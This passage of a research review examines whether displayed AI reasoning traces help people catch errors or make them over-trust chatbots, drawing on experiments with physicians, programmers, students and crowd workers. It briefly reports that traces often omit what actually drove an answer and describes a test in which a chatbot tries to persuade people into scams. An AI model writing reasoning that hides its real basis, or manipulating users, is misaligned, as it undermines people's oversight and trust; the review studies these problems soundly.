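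Physicians also respond strongly to sources that seem to support an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

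This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the AI's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to say it did. Also, every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show how many would have given up a right answer without them.

Only one of the medical studies used the traces of a reasoning model. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare two versions of OpenAI's o3, one of which could use tools such as a literature search. The physicians preferred the trace with visible tool use in 84% of 315 cases. However, only three physicians took part, and none made decisions without a trace.

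Yan and colleagues also report overreliance, which they define as a physician ranking a model's wrong answer first for willingness to adopt it. But the physicians had to rank three models' answers, so one came first even if all three were wrong. A first-place ranking is therefore weak evidence that a physician would have acted on the answer.

People can rely heavily on AI even without an explanation, which limits how much a trace can increase that reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The review found no studies that directly tested whether the fluent text of language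 models strengthens this tendency to rely on AI.

### When trust and reliance move apart

Programmers in one experiment trusted the AI most when it explained the most, but that was not when they followed it most. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python programs. Each participant used three versions of an AI reviewer based on GPT-4o:

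| | Recommendation only | With review comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |

The detailed explanations may have given people more to object to. All the comments that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from that version. One participant accepted a change that the AI had advised rejecting, and explained, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it." Supporters of visible reasoning hope for this kind of scrutiny, but here it led to the wrong decision, because the AI's recommendation always matched the software project's actual decision.

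The experiment can't measure overreliance because participants never saw a wrong recommendation. The difference in agreement between the two versions with explanations was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error in the random assignment made some code changes appear more often with one version than another, so the code changes themselves may have caused part of the differences between versions.

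Other researchers have found only a loose link between trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more, but trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that shows which claims in an AI's answer have support in research papers lowered trust among 26 participants without detectably changing how much they relied on the answers. Some of them may have been too busy learning the interface to edit the AI's text.

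The rise of about 0.2 points in trust that Fernandes and colleagues measured therefore can't be converted into a number of extra answers accepted. But it may still matter, because in the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. One of them said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If a trace makes people trust a chatbot slightly more, they may open fewer sources, even if they don't immediately accept more answers. Neither of the large experiments on displayed reasoning could test this, because they gave participants no source to open.

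## Do displayed traces help people catch errors?

Someone who reads a trace may be looking for a wrong answer or for flawed reasoning, and one can occur without the other. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. Although the model was trained only on valid traces, 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces. A reader who spotted the flaw in one of these traces and rejected the answer would have rejected a correct answer.

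In one experiment, Palod and colleagues asked people whether an AI's answer was correct. In another, Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) asked people whether an AI's reasoning contained an error.

### Judging answers with five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Everyone judged eight exam problems, four of which the AI had answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One of the problems was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which the AI correctly gave as π²/4 − 2. The groups saw different material:

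- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Raw trace:** DeepSeek R1's unedited text. For the integral, it runs to several hundred words, repeatedly questions its own method, and ends by working out how to format the answer.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation:** a post-hoc argument for the answer. The instructions to the model that wrote it presented the answer as correct even when it was wrong.
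- **Two-sided explanation:** reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might be incorrect. For the integral, the second part lists things that could have gone wrong, such as a sign error that would lead to option B, without claiming that the AI had made any of these mistakes.

The table gives the paper's acceptance rates and false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong). Discrimination is calculated from the acceptance rates. The next part of this section explains the ranges in brackets.

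| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (95% interval) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points (−8 to 20) | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points (8 to 34) | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points (2 to 28) | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points (3 to 29) | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points (7 to 35) | 40.9% |

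In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative". They write that both make people accept more answers, correct or not, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The paper's own figures don't support this claim for traces. If traces had only persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too, but it stayed at about 54%. Acceptance rose only for right answers, so discrimination was 21 points, the same as with two-sided explanations. Summaries, which are closer to what most commercial chatbots display, also did better than the answer alone on both right and wrong answers.

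The results for false trust lead to the same conclusion. With traces, people accepted 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so false trust was 54 ÷ 129, or 41.9%. False trust was highest in the answer-only group, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge the answer-only group's result and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subject, but they had assigned people to groups at random, so this limitation should have applied equally to all five groups.

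Traces didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Participants rejected about 46 of every 100 with or without a trace, though those who saw one rejected fewer right answers. People rejected more than half of the wrong answers (53 of 100) only when they saw two-sided explanations, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people with traces did. That might be a good trade where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose.

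### How certain are these differences?

With only 25 people per group, chance could have produced much of this pattern. A rough margin of error for discrimination is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

Here p is the share of right answers that people accepted, q is the share of wrong answers they accepted, and n is the number of judgements behind each share. For traces, n is 100 and the margin is 13 points, so the data are compatible with a true value from about 8 to 34. The percentages for answers alone and for two-sided explanations are consistent with 96 judgements rather than 100, perhaps because each group was missing one person's data. The formula treats judgements as independent, although each person made eight, so the ranges are only a guide.

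The difference between groups is even less certain. Discrimination was 15 points higher with traces than with answers alone, but the interval runs from about −4 to 34, so traces may have made no difference or helped a great deal. Acceptance of wrong answers could have fallen or risen by as much as 14 points, so overreliance may also have increased substantially. Only the rise in acceptance of right answers is distinguishable from zero, and only just, with an interval from about 2 to 28 points.

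The same applies to two-sided explanations, whose advantage over answers alone was also 15 points. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests or intervals for these results. They would have needed more than 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference.

Other experiments with written explanations, though not with raw traces, don't settle the matter:

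- *Gains on both kinds of answer.* In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions. With a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only its prediction. They also reached the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%).
- *A gain and a loss.* *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the second case, people who saw an explanation but no sources were right only 17.2% of the time.
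- *More reliance without more accuracy.* In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more but did not improve their decisions. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right.

The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. An LSAT problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. An explanation of a factual claim often adds more claims that the reader would have to look up. But Fernandes and colleagues found no gain from reasoning summaries on LSAT-style problems, so being able to check the steps is evidently not enough.

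### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing each answer, participants in the five-group experiment said whether they could solve the problem themselves. The table shows how many of their judgements about the AI's answers were correct.

| | Knew the answer at once | Thought they could solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
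| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they could not solve a problem did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the answer, and best when they saw the raw trace. Their false trust was also lowest with traces, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues still recommend two-sided explanations for these users, but they compared those explanations mainly with summaries.

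People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw no explanation. Perhaps reading a long trace or a list of objections led some of them to abandon a sound judgement. But the groups in this column may be tiny. For instance, 63.6% could be 7 out of 11 or 14 out of 22. People also rated their own familiarity, so those who said they knew the answer in one group may have been more capable than those in another.

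After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations scored highest even though a different model wrote them after the AI had answered. Bhambri and colleagues found the same preference for tidy text over the model's own working.

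The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of answers people accepted in each case:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 4 points |
| Trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 30 points |
| Two-sided explanation rated helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 27 points |
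| Two-sided explanation rated unhelpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 2 points |

When people felt that a trace had explained the answer, they accepted it nearly every time, right or wrong, which fits the claim that traces persuade without informing. They could tell right answers from wrong ones almost only when they found the trace unhelpful, so a confusing trace may work as a warning. By contrast, people shown two-sided explanations judged answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful.

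Palod and colleagues caution against counting the unhelpful traces as a success. They argue that a poor explanation creates distrust, which helped here because most of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong. However, the majority was slim (49 of 87), and participants rejected 78% of the wrong answers but only 47% of the right ones, so their distrust was fairly selective. A bigger problem for the argument is that participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer for another reason.

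### Flaws planted in the reasoning

The exam problems came with whatever mistakes the model had made. To find out which flaws readers notice, Park and colleagues put the flaws in themselves. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, write a step-by-step argument for a verdict. They then left each argument clean or added one flaw. Suppose a scenario shows a woman taking an umbrella from a café stand, and the argument notes that the name tag on it is someone else's (the example is invented). The three types of flaw would be:

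- **Omission:** delete a step that the verdict depends on, such as the one about the name tag, and smooth over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** rewrite a step to deny its main claim, so that the umbrella is suddenly her own.
- **Invented detail:** add something plausible that is in neither the image nor the text, such as a waiter shouting at her.

Each scenario had two versions, one with the verdict the benchmark's human annotators chose and one with the opposite verdict. Eight hundred Americans each saw a single case and said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

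| | Clean | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Difference from clean | – | 24 points | 54 points | 51 points |
| Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | 4.21 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 3.38 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% for clean arguments is the false-alarm rate, or how often people reported an error in reasoning that had none. Some people who reported an error in a flawed argument would presumably have done so anyway, so the second row is a better measure of what they noticed. By that measure, people noticed contradictions and invented details about twice as often as omissions. The layout of the reasoning can also affect the false-alarm rate, as Lim, Shin and Hong found in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026).

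People partly judged the reasoning by its conclusion. Only 4% reported an error in a clean argument when its verdict matched the annotators' choice, compared with 27% when it didn't. Reports of errors in flawed arguments rose by a similar amount, 17 to 27 points, when the verdict didn't match. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with a verdict as evidence of bad reasoning. But if an argument's steps follow from one another and most people still reject its verdict, they would probably reject one of its premises too, so some of these false alarms may be fair objections.

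Park and colleagues found that trust fell with every type of flaw, although their abstract says users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". Trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82), but trust was about one point lower with contradictions and invented details. It was 0.37 points lower with omissions, which was also statistically significant.

Flawed arguments seem to have lowered trust mainly when people noticed the flaw. Among people who saw a flawed argument, average trust was 1.99 if they reported an error and 3.12 if they didn't, which is close to the 3.23 for clean arguments. But people weren't randomly assigned to notice errors, and those who distrust AI may look harder for them. Participants also answered the question about errors before rating their trust, and saying yes may have lowered their rating.

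In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, participants missed it and still gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The appendix appears to define the same measure but reports 42% for omissions with correct verdicts and 35% for omissions with incorrect ones, which can't average 27.5%. Omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

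Every participant saw an argument, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the reasoning makes people better or worse at judging a verdict. Average agreement with clean arguments was 5.86 when the verdict matched the annotators' choice and 2.54 when it didn't, so participants did not accept an argument just because it was clean. They could rely on their own moral intuitions for a question about an umbrella, which few people could do for the value of an integral.

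### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the reasoning sounded by adding words like "might" and "perhaps" to some arguments and "definitely" or "it is evident that" to others, without changing the content.

| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

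People reported fewer errors when the text sounded confident, and the effect was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust barely changed. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, a closing sentence expressing confidence or doubt changed how many answers people accepted. That sentence explicitly described the AI's own reasoning, which may be harder to ignore than a few adverbs.

The reporting rates must include the clean arguments, because the three flawed types alone average 58%. Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. The effect was also modest, at 6.5 points between neutral and confident wording. But it is worrying for everyday oversight, because a writer can add "definitely" to a bad argument as easily as to a good one. Park and colleagues found that six current models used confident words in roughly 35%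 to 50% of their moral reasoning and words of doubt in 24% to 48%.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has no sentence to check when something has been left out. According to *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, people can't perceive an absence directly and have to infer it from the belief that they would have noticed the thing if it had been there. Even in simple visual tasks, they are slower to report that something is missing than that it is present. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem among consumers, who find it surprisingly hard to notice what a one-sided advertisement leaves out.

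To notice a missing step, a reader needs some idea of which steps to expect. A physicist reading a solution may wonder why it never mentions friction. People who asked the chatbot because they know no physics wouldn't know to expect friction, so they are the least able to catch the omission even though they most need to.

Readers also fill gaps without noticing. People often leave out obvious premises, and listeners are usually right to supply them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to mention. Others may have noticed the gap but answered no because they were asked about "a factual or logical error", and a missing step isn't clearly either. The 39.4% may therefore understate how many people noticed something missing.

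AI systems that check text have the same weakness, but more specific instructions reduce it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges notice errors in AI-written notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs scored 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

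Rewording the question helped little. Results were better when the AI first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, which let it check for specific facts instead of searching for whatever was missing. Even then, the best method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave their planted flaws to an AI judge. It caught 31% of the omissions when asked the same general question as people. When given definitions of the three types of flaw, it caught 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. When told to look for missing premises, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the clean arguments. They did not test whether similar instructions would help people.

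Evidence from doctors complicates this account. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of them considered the drafts trustworthy. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors. But *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, concludes from several simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

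Four faulty drafts are too few to compare types of error confidently. The physicians also were not asked after each draft whether it contained an error, unlike Park and colleagues' participants. People who are skimming may overlook a false statement as easily as an omission, so omissions may be harder to catch only when people are looking for mistakes.

When a trace leaves out a hint that led to the answer, as in the hint experiments, the omission is even harder to notice because the written argument may have no gap.

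### From a flawed step to a wrong answer

Together, the two experiments are consistent with readers getting some information from displayed reasoning. Readers notice many blatant flaws and lower their trust accordingly, but they miss most gaps. The experiments don't support the claim that people trust whatever reasoning they see, nor do they establish that a trace helps people reject wrong answers.

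The two studies also don't show whether noticing flaws in real traces helps people catch wrong answers. Palod and colleagues did not record which flaws their traces contained or which ones people noticed. Park and colleagues recorded both, but each of their scenarios had the same type of flaw whether the verdict was correct or incorrect. Finding a flaw therefore didn't help participants tell whether the verdict was right, and those who agreed less after finding one did not make better decisions. In real traces, a flaw is a useful warning only so far as it tends to accompany wrong answers.

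Flaws were also much more common in that experiment than they are in practice. Participants had roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing a flawed argument. When Park and colleagues had an AI judge examine the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote about similar scenarios, it found some flaw in 19% to 26% of cases, depending on the instructions GPT-5.2 had received, and omissions were the most common type across the six models they tested. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 arguments are flawed and that readers report errors at the rates in the experiment:

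| | If the flaws are omissions | If the flaws are contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments in which readers report an error | 79 of 200 | 138 of 200 |
| Clean arguments in which readers report an error | 124 of 800 | 124 of 800 |
| Chance of a flaw when the reader reports one | 39% | 53% |
| Chance of a flaw when the reader reports none | 15% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, about half of the errors readers report are false alarms, or more if the flaws are omissions. A reader who thinks they have found a mistake in a trace therefore has good reason to check the answer another way, but not to reject it outright. Finding no mistake is only mildly reassuring. It lowers the chance of a contradiction in the argument from 20% to 8%, but the chance of a missing necessary step only from 20% to 15%.

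## Do mistaken beliefs cause the misplaced trust?

Readers catch some of the flaws in a trace, yet people who see reasoning trust a chatbot slightly more, and in the hiring experiment they agreed with it slightly more often. A plausible explanation is that they mistake the trace for the thinking that produced the answer, and so trust the answer too much. For this to be right, users must hold that belief, it must be wrong, and it must lead them to accept more answers. There is good evidence that traces often omit what drove an answer, and some evidence that users think otherwise. Researchers have mostly assumed that this belief causes users to accept more answers.

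Palod and colleagues "speculate" that traces mislead people because they sound plausible and resemble the steps a human expert might go through. These are two explanations, since plausible text could also persuade someone who knows that a different model wrote it afterwards. Lin argues for a link between folk theories and errors in how people judge and use language models, but doesn't test whether correcting a theory changes anyone's behaviour.

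### What the competing explanations predict

At least four other explanations could account for the same results. They differ most clearly in what should happen when users learn that a trace may not show how the model got its answer.

| Why people accept the answer | What should make them accept more | Effect of learning that the trace may be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| They take the text for the thinking behind the answer | Any text they take for the model's thinking | The trace loses much of its influence |
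| Fluent text feels true | Text that is plausible and easy to read | Little change |
| Length and delay suggest effort | More text, a longer wait or visible work | Little change, if they still think the model worked hard |
| A confident tone persuades | Phrases such as "I am sure" | Little change |
| The trace contains good arguments | Sound arguments, which should be more common for right answers | Little change, because they can check an argument whoever wrote it |

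The last explanation doesn't involve misplaced trust. If it is correct, a trace should mainly raise acceptance of right answers, as it does in Palod's figures for raw traces. The effort explanation involves a different belief about the model, that so much text must have taken a lot of work. A user may believe this while doubting that the text is an accurate record.

Palod's experiment can't separate these explanations. People accepted no more wrong answers when shown a real trace than when shown a one-sided argument written afterwards. But most people said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, so they may have taken those for the model's thinking too.

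### Longer explanations make people more confident

The best evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In its second experiment, 179 people each read 40 answers by a language model and estimated the chance that each was correct. The model had chosen each answer before writing an explanation for it. The researchers varied how confident the explanation sounded (unsure, somewhat sure or sure) and how long it was. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and a third kind only stated the model's confidence, without giving reasons.

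Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

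This result counts against the idea that longer explanations persuade because they contain better arguments, since better arguments should have improved the scores. It also shows that text other than a trace can raise confidence. However, the long explanations also contained more facts and reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of plausibility. Tone also had a strong effect, as the closing sentences about certainty did in Sun's experiment. Because the researchers made the model sound sure or unsure regardless of how likely it was to be right, the tone would have misled people about as often as it helped them.

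*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. That would explain why reasons increased confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Length alone is a weaker explanation. In the hiring experiment, one paragraph of reasoning raised agreement about as much as three. DeepSeek R1's raw traces were far longer than the explanations in Steyvers' study but hard to read, and in Palod's small groups, people who saw them did not accept more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. If fluency matters more than length, a readable summary could be more persuasive than the trace it came from, but no experiment has compared the two with enough people to show this.

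### Effort and waiting

People often value a product more if they think it took more work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe research by Kruger and colleagues (2004) in which people rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make. They also describe Buell and Norton's (2011) study, which established the "labour illusion". On simulated travel and dating websites, users who watched a display of the site searching valued the service more than users who received identical results immediately.

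Seeing the service work made users value it more, but having it search more sites did not. When Buell and Norton showed the same work over waits of 10 to 60 seconds, users preferred the version with the display at every length but tended to value the service less as the wait grew. A reasoning trace also displays work. If it has a similar effect, users should value an answer more when it comes with a trace, even if they never read the trace, and a longer wait should not make them value it more.

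Apparent effort can make people trust a machine less. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study by Efendić and colleagues (2020) in which people considered slow predictions by algorithms less accurate and relied on them less. People regard prediction as easy for an algorithm, so they take slowness as a sign of trouble rather than care. A chatbot's "thinking" may therefore impress people when the question seems hard and worry them when it seems simple.

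Tan and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people who used image generators sometimes rated identical pictures more highly after a longer wait. Tan's own participants rated a chatbot's replies as less useful after a 2-second wait than after a 9-second one, but the length of the wait did not change behaviour such as how often they sent a new prompt or copied the chatbot's text. A longer wait can thus give an impression of effort that raises ratings without changing behaviour.

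Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a similar result in a field study of people using chatbots on their own initiative. On the French comparison site, doubling the wait for an answer raised that answer's chance of winning a vote by at most 1.4 percentage points, and possibly not at all. It also made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. A follow-up question is one of the easier ways to check an answer, so a slow chatbot might get less scrutiny just because people lose patience.

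Text that appears gradually may also persuade people for reasons unrelated to effort. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026) in which people accepted AI replies more readily when they appeared word by word rather than line by line. The researchers attribute this to greater immersion, and the effect was weaker when people needed to understand the content.

The hiring experiment ruled out waiting time as the reason brief reasoning raised agreement. The visible work and the arguments themselves could each still be part of the reason.

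### Do people take more advice from a chatbot that seems to have a mind?

If people trust a trace because it looks like thought, those who believe more strongly that chatbots can think should be more willing to follow what chatbots say. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested a version of this idea with 410 Americans in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. They also rated whether it was conscious.

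In a separate task, participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right 62% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. A rating 10 points higher out of 100 was associated with roughly 3 percentage points more advice-taking. Those who believed more strongly that it could have feelings took slightly less advice. Belief in its consciousness had little relationship with advice-taking, and the data were strong evidence against a positive relationship. Yet people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general.

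A user moved to tears by a trace therefore won't necessarily accept a wrong answer. Users who think the chatbot is clever tend to follow its advice more, which fits the theory by Lack and colleagues that people defer when they also think the chatbot knows better. But this belief isn't always mistaken, since a chatbot often knows more than its user about population figures. The study is also correlational. People who like using ChatGPT may both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice, without either causing the other.

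Participants in this experiment saw no reasoning, but when ChatGPT's supposed choice differed from theirs, they switched to it 58% of the time. Because the advice was no better than their own judgment, their accuracy hardly changed (62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after). People can therefore rely too much on a chatbot without any false belief about a reasoning trace.

### Changing beliefs without changing reliance

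A stronger test changes what people believe and then measures what they do. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos of under five minutes that described language models differently. One explained how the models generate text, one described them as tools for particular tasks, and one presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Three groups each watched one of the videos, and a fourth group watched none.

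In the first study, with 470 Americans, the companion video made people attribute more mental capacities to language models (2.76 on a seven-point scale, versus 2.40 in the other groups). The other two videos did not change these beliefs. The second study, with 604 people, replicated this result and added a test of reliance.

Participants in the second study answered eight difficult factual questions, each after seeing an answer and explanation from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the explanations contradicted the answer. In one response, Theta said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had completely banned diving there. The researchers varied the two flaws independently, so a contradictory explanation was as likely to come with a right answer as with a wrong one.

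| | No video | Machine video | Tool video | Companion video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Theta overall | 75.8% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 76.6% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. The companion video changed beliefs about minds but not how often people followed the chatbot, while the machine video affected behaviour without changing those beliefs. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones, but those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory ones.

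This is perhaps the best evidence so far that knowing how a model works makes people read its explanations more critically, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. Half of the contradictory explanations came with right answers, so rejecting more of the answers that had such explanations would not by itself make people more accurate. Across the whole experiment, people agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, probably because some questions had surprising answers.

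Other attempts to change beliefs about AI have had mixed results. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people read news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and the wording did not affect which mental capacities they attributed to the models. A news story may not be enough to change people's minds. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found lower reliance among people who had learned about values an AI might have, so a message can reduce reliance without correcting a belief about how the AI reaches its answers.

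### Teaching people how chatbots work

If false beliefs cause overreliance, correcting them should reduce it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT. Nineteen also read that it is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, saw examples of its errors, and got tips on how to use it. The students then chose whether to use ChatGPT's recommendations on eight mathematics puzzles, four of which ChatGPT had got wrong.

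The acceptance rates for right answers and the discrimination scores below come from the published rates of over- and under-reliance.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discrimination | 25 points | 14 points |

The lesson made students reject significantly more correct recommendations. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, which could also easily be due to chance in such a small group. Students seem to have become more suspicious in general rather than better at finding errors. The lesson may also have been too weak, because students who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than students who did not.

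Simply telling people to be suspicious may do no better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with AI advice that got worse during part of the experiment, and told some of them to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by their research project, this instruction did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. Participants had no argument to read, however, and a warning might help more when there is a trace to examine.

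Some earlier results are more encouraging. Puppart and Aru describe an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced overreliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. They also describe one by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify the AI's output reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. Unlike a general warning, a warning about when the AI is likely to fail gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

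More active teaching can also change behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) developed a 15-minute game in which players act as a language model in training. They choose the next word, imitate sample answers, and then pick which of two replies would earn the higher reward. Of the 274 American participants, 141 played the game and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each participant to donate to charity, hand over money for no clear purpose, or book a hotel it had marked as featured, with no real money at stake.

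The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of players would have been. The true reduction in odds could be from about 4% to 65%.

It is unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, but people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The game also showed examples of manipulation and how a model can use emotional appeals, so players may have learned to recognise sales tactics rather than corrected a belief about language models. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that players resisted the charity as well as the scam.

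*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a classroom study, looked at habits closer to everyday oversight. It reports that middle-school students who attended a short workshop were less willing to accept vague prompts for a science problem. They also asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce an inadequate answer, and gave more weight to the prompt's quality when judging the answers. The workshop taught them how to use a chatbot as well as how to think about it, so the improvement may not have come from better beliefs.

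### Does expertise protect people?

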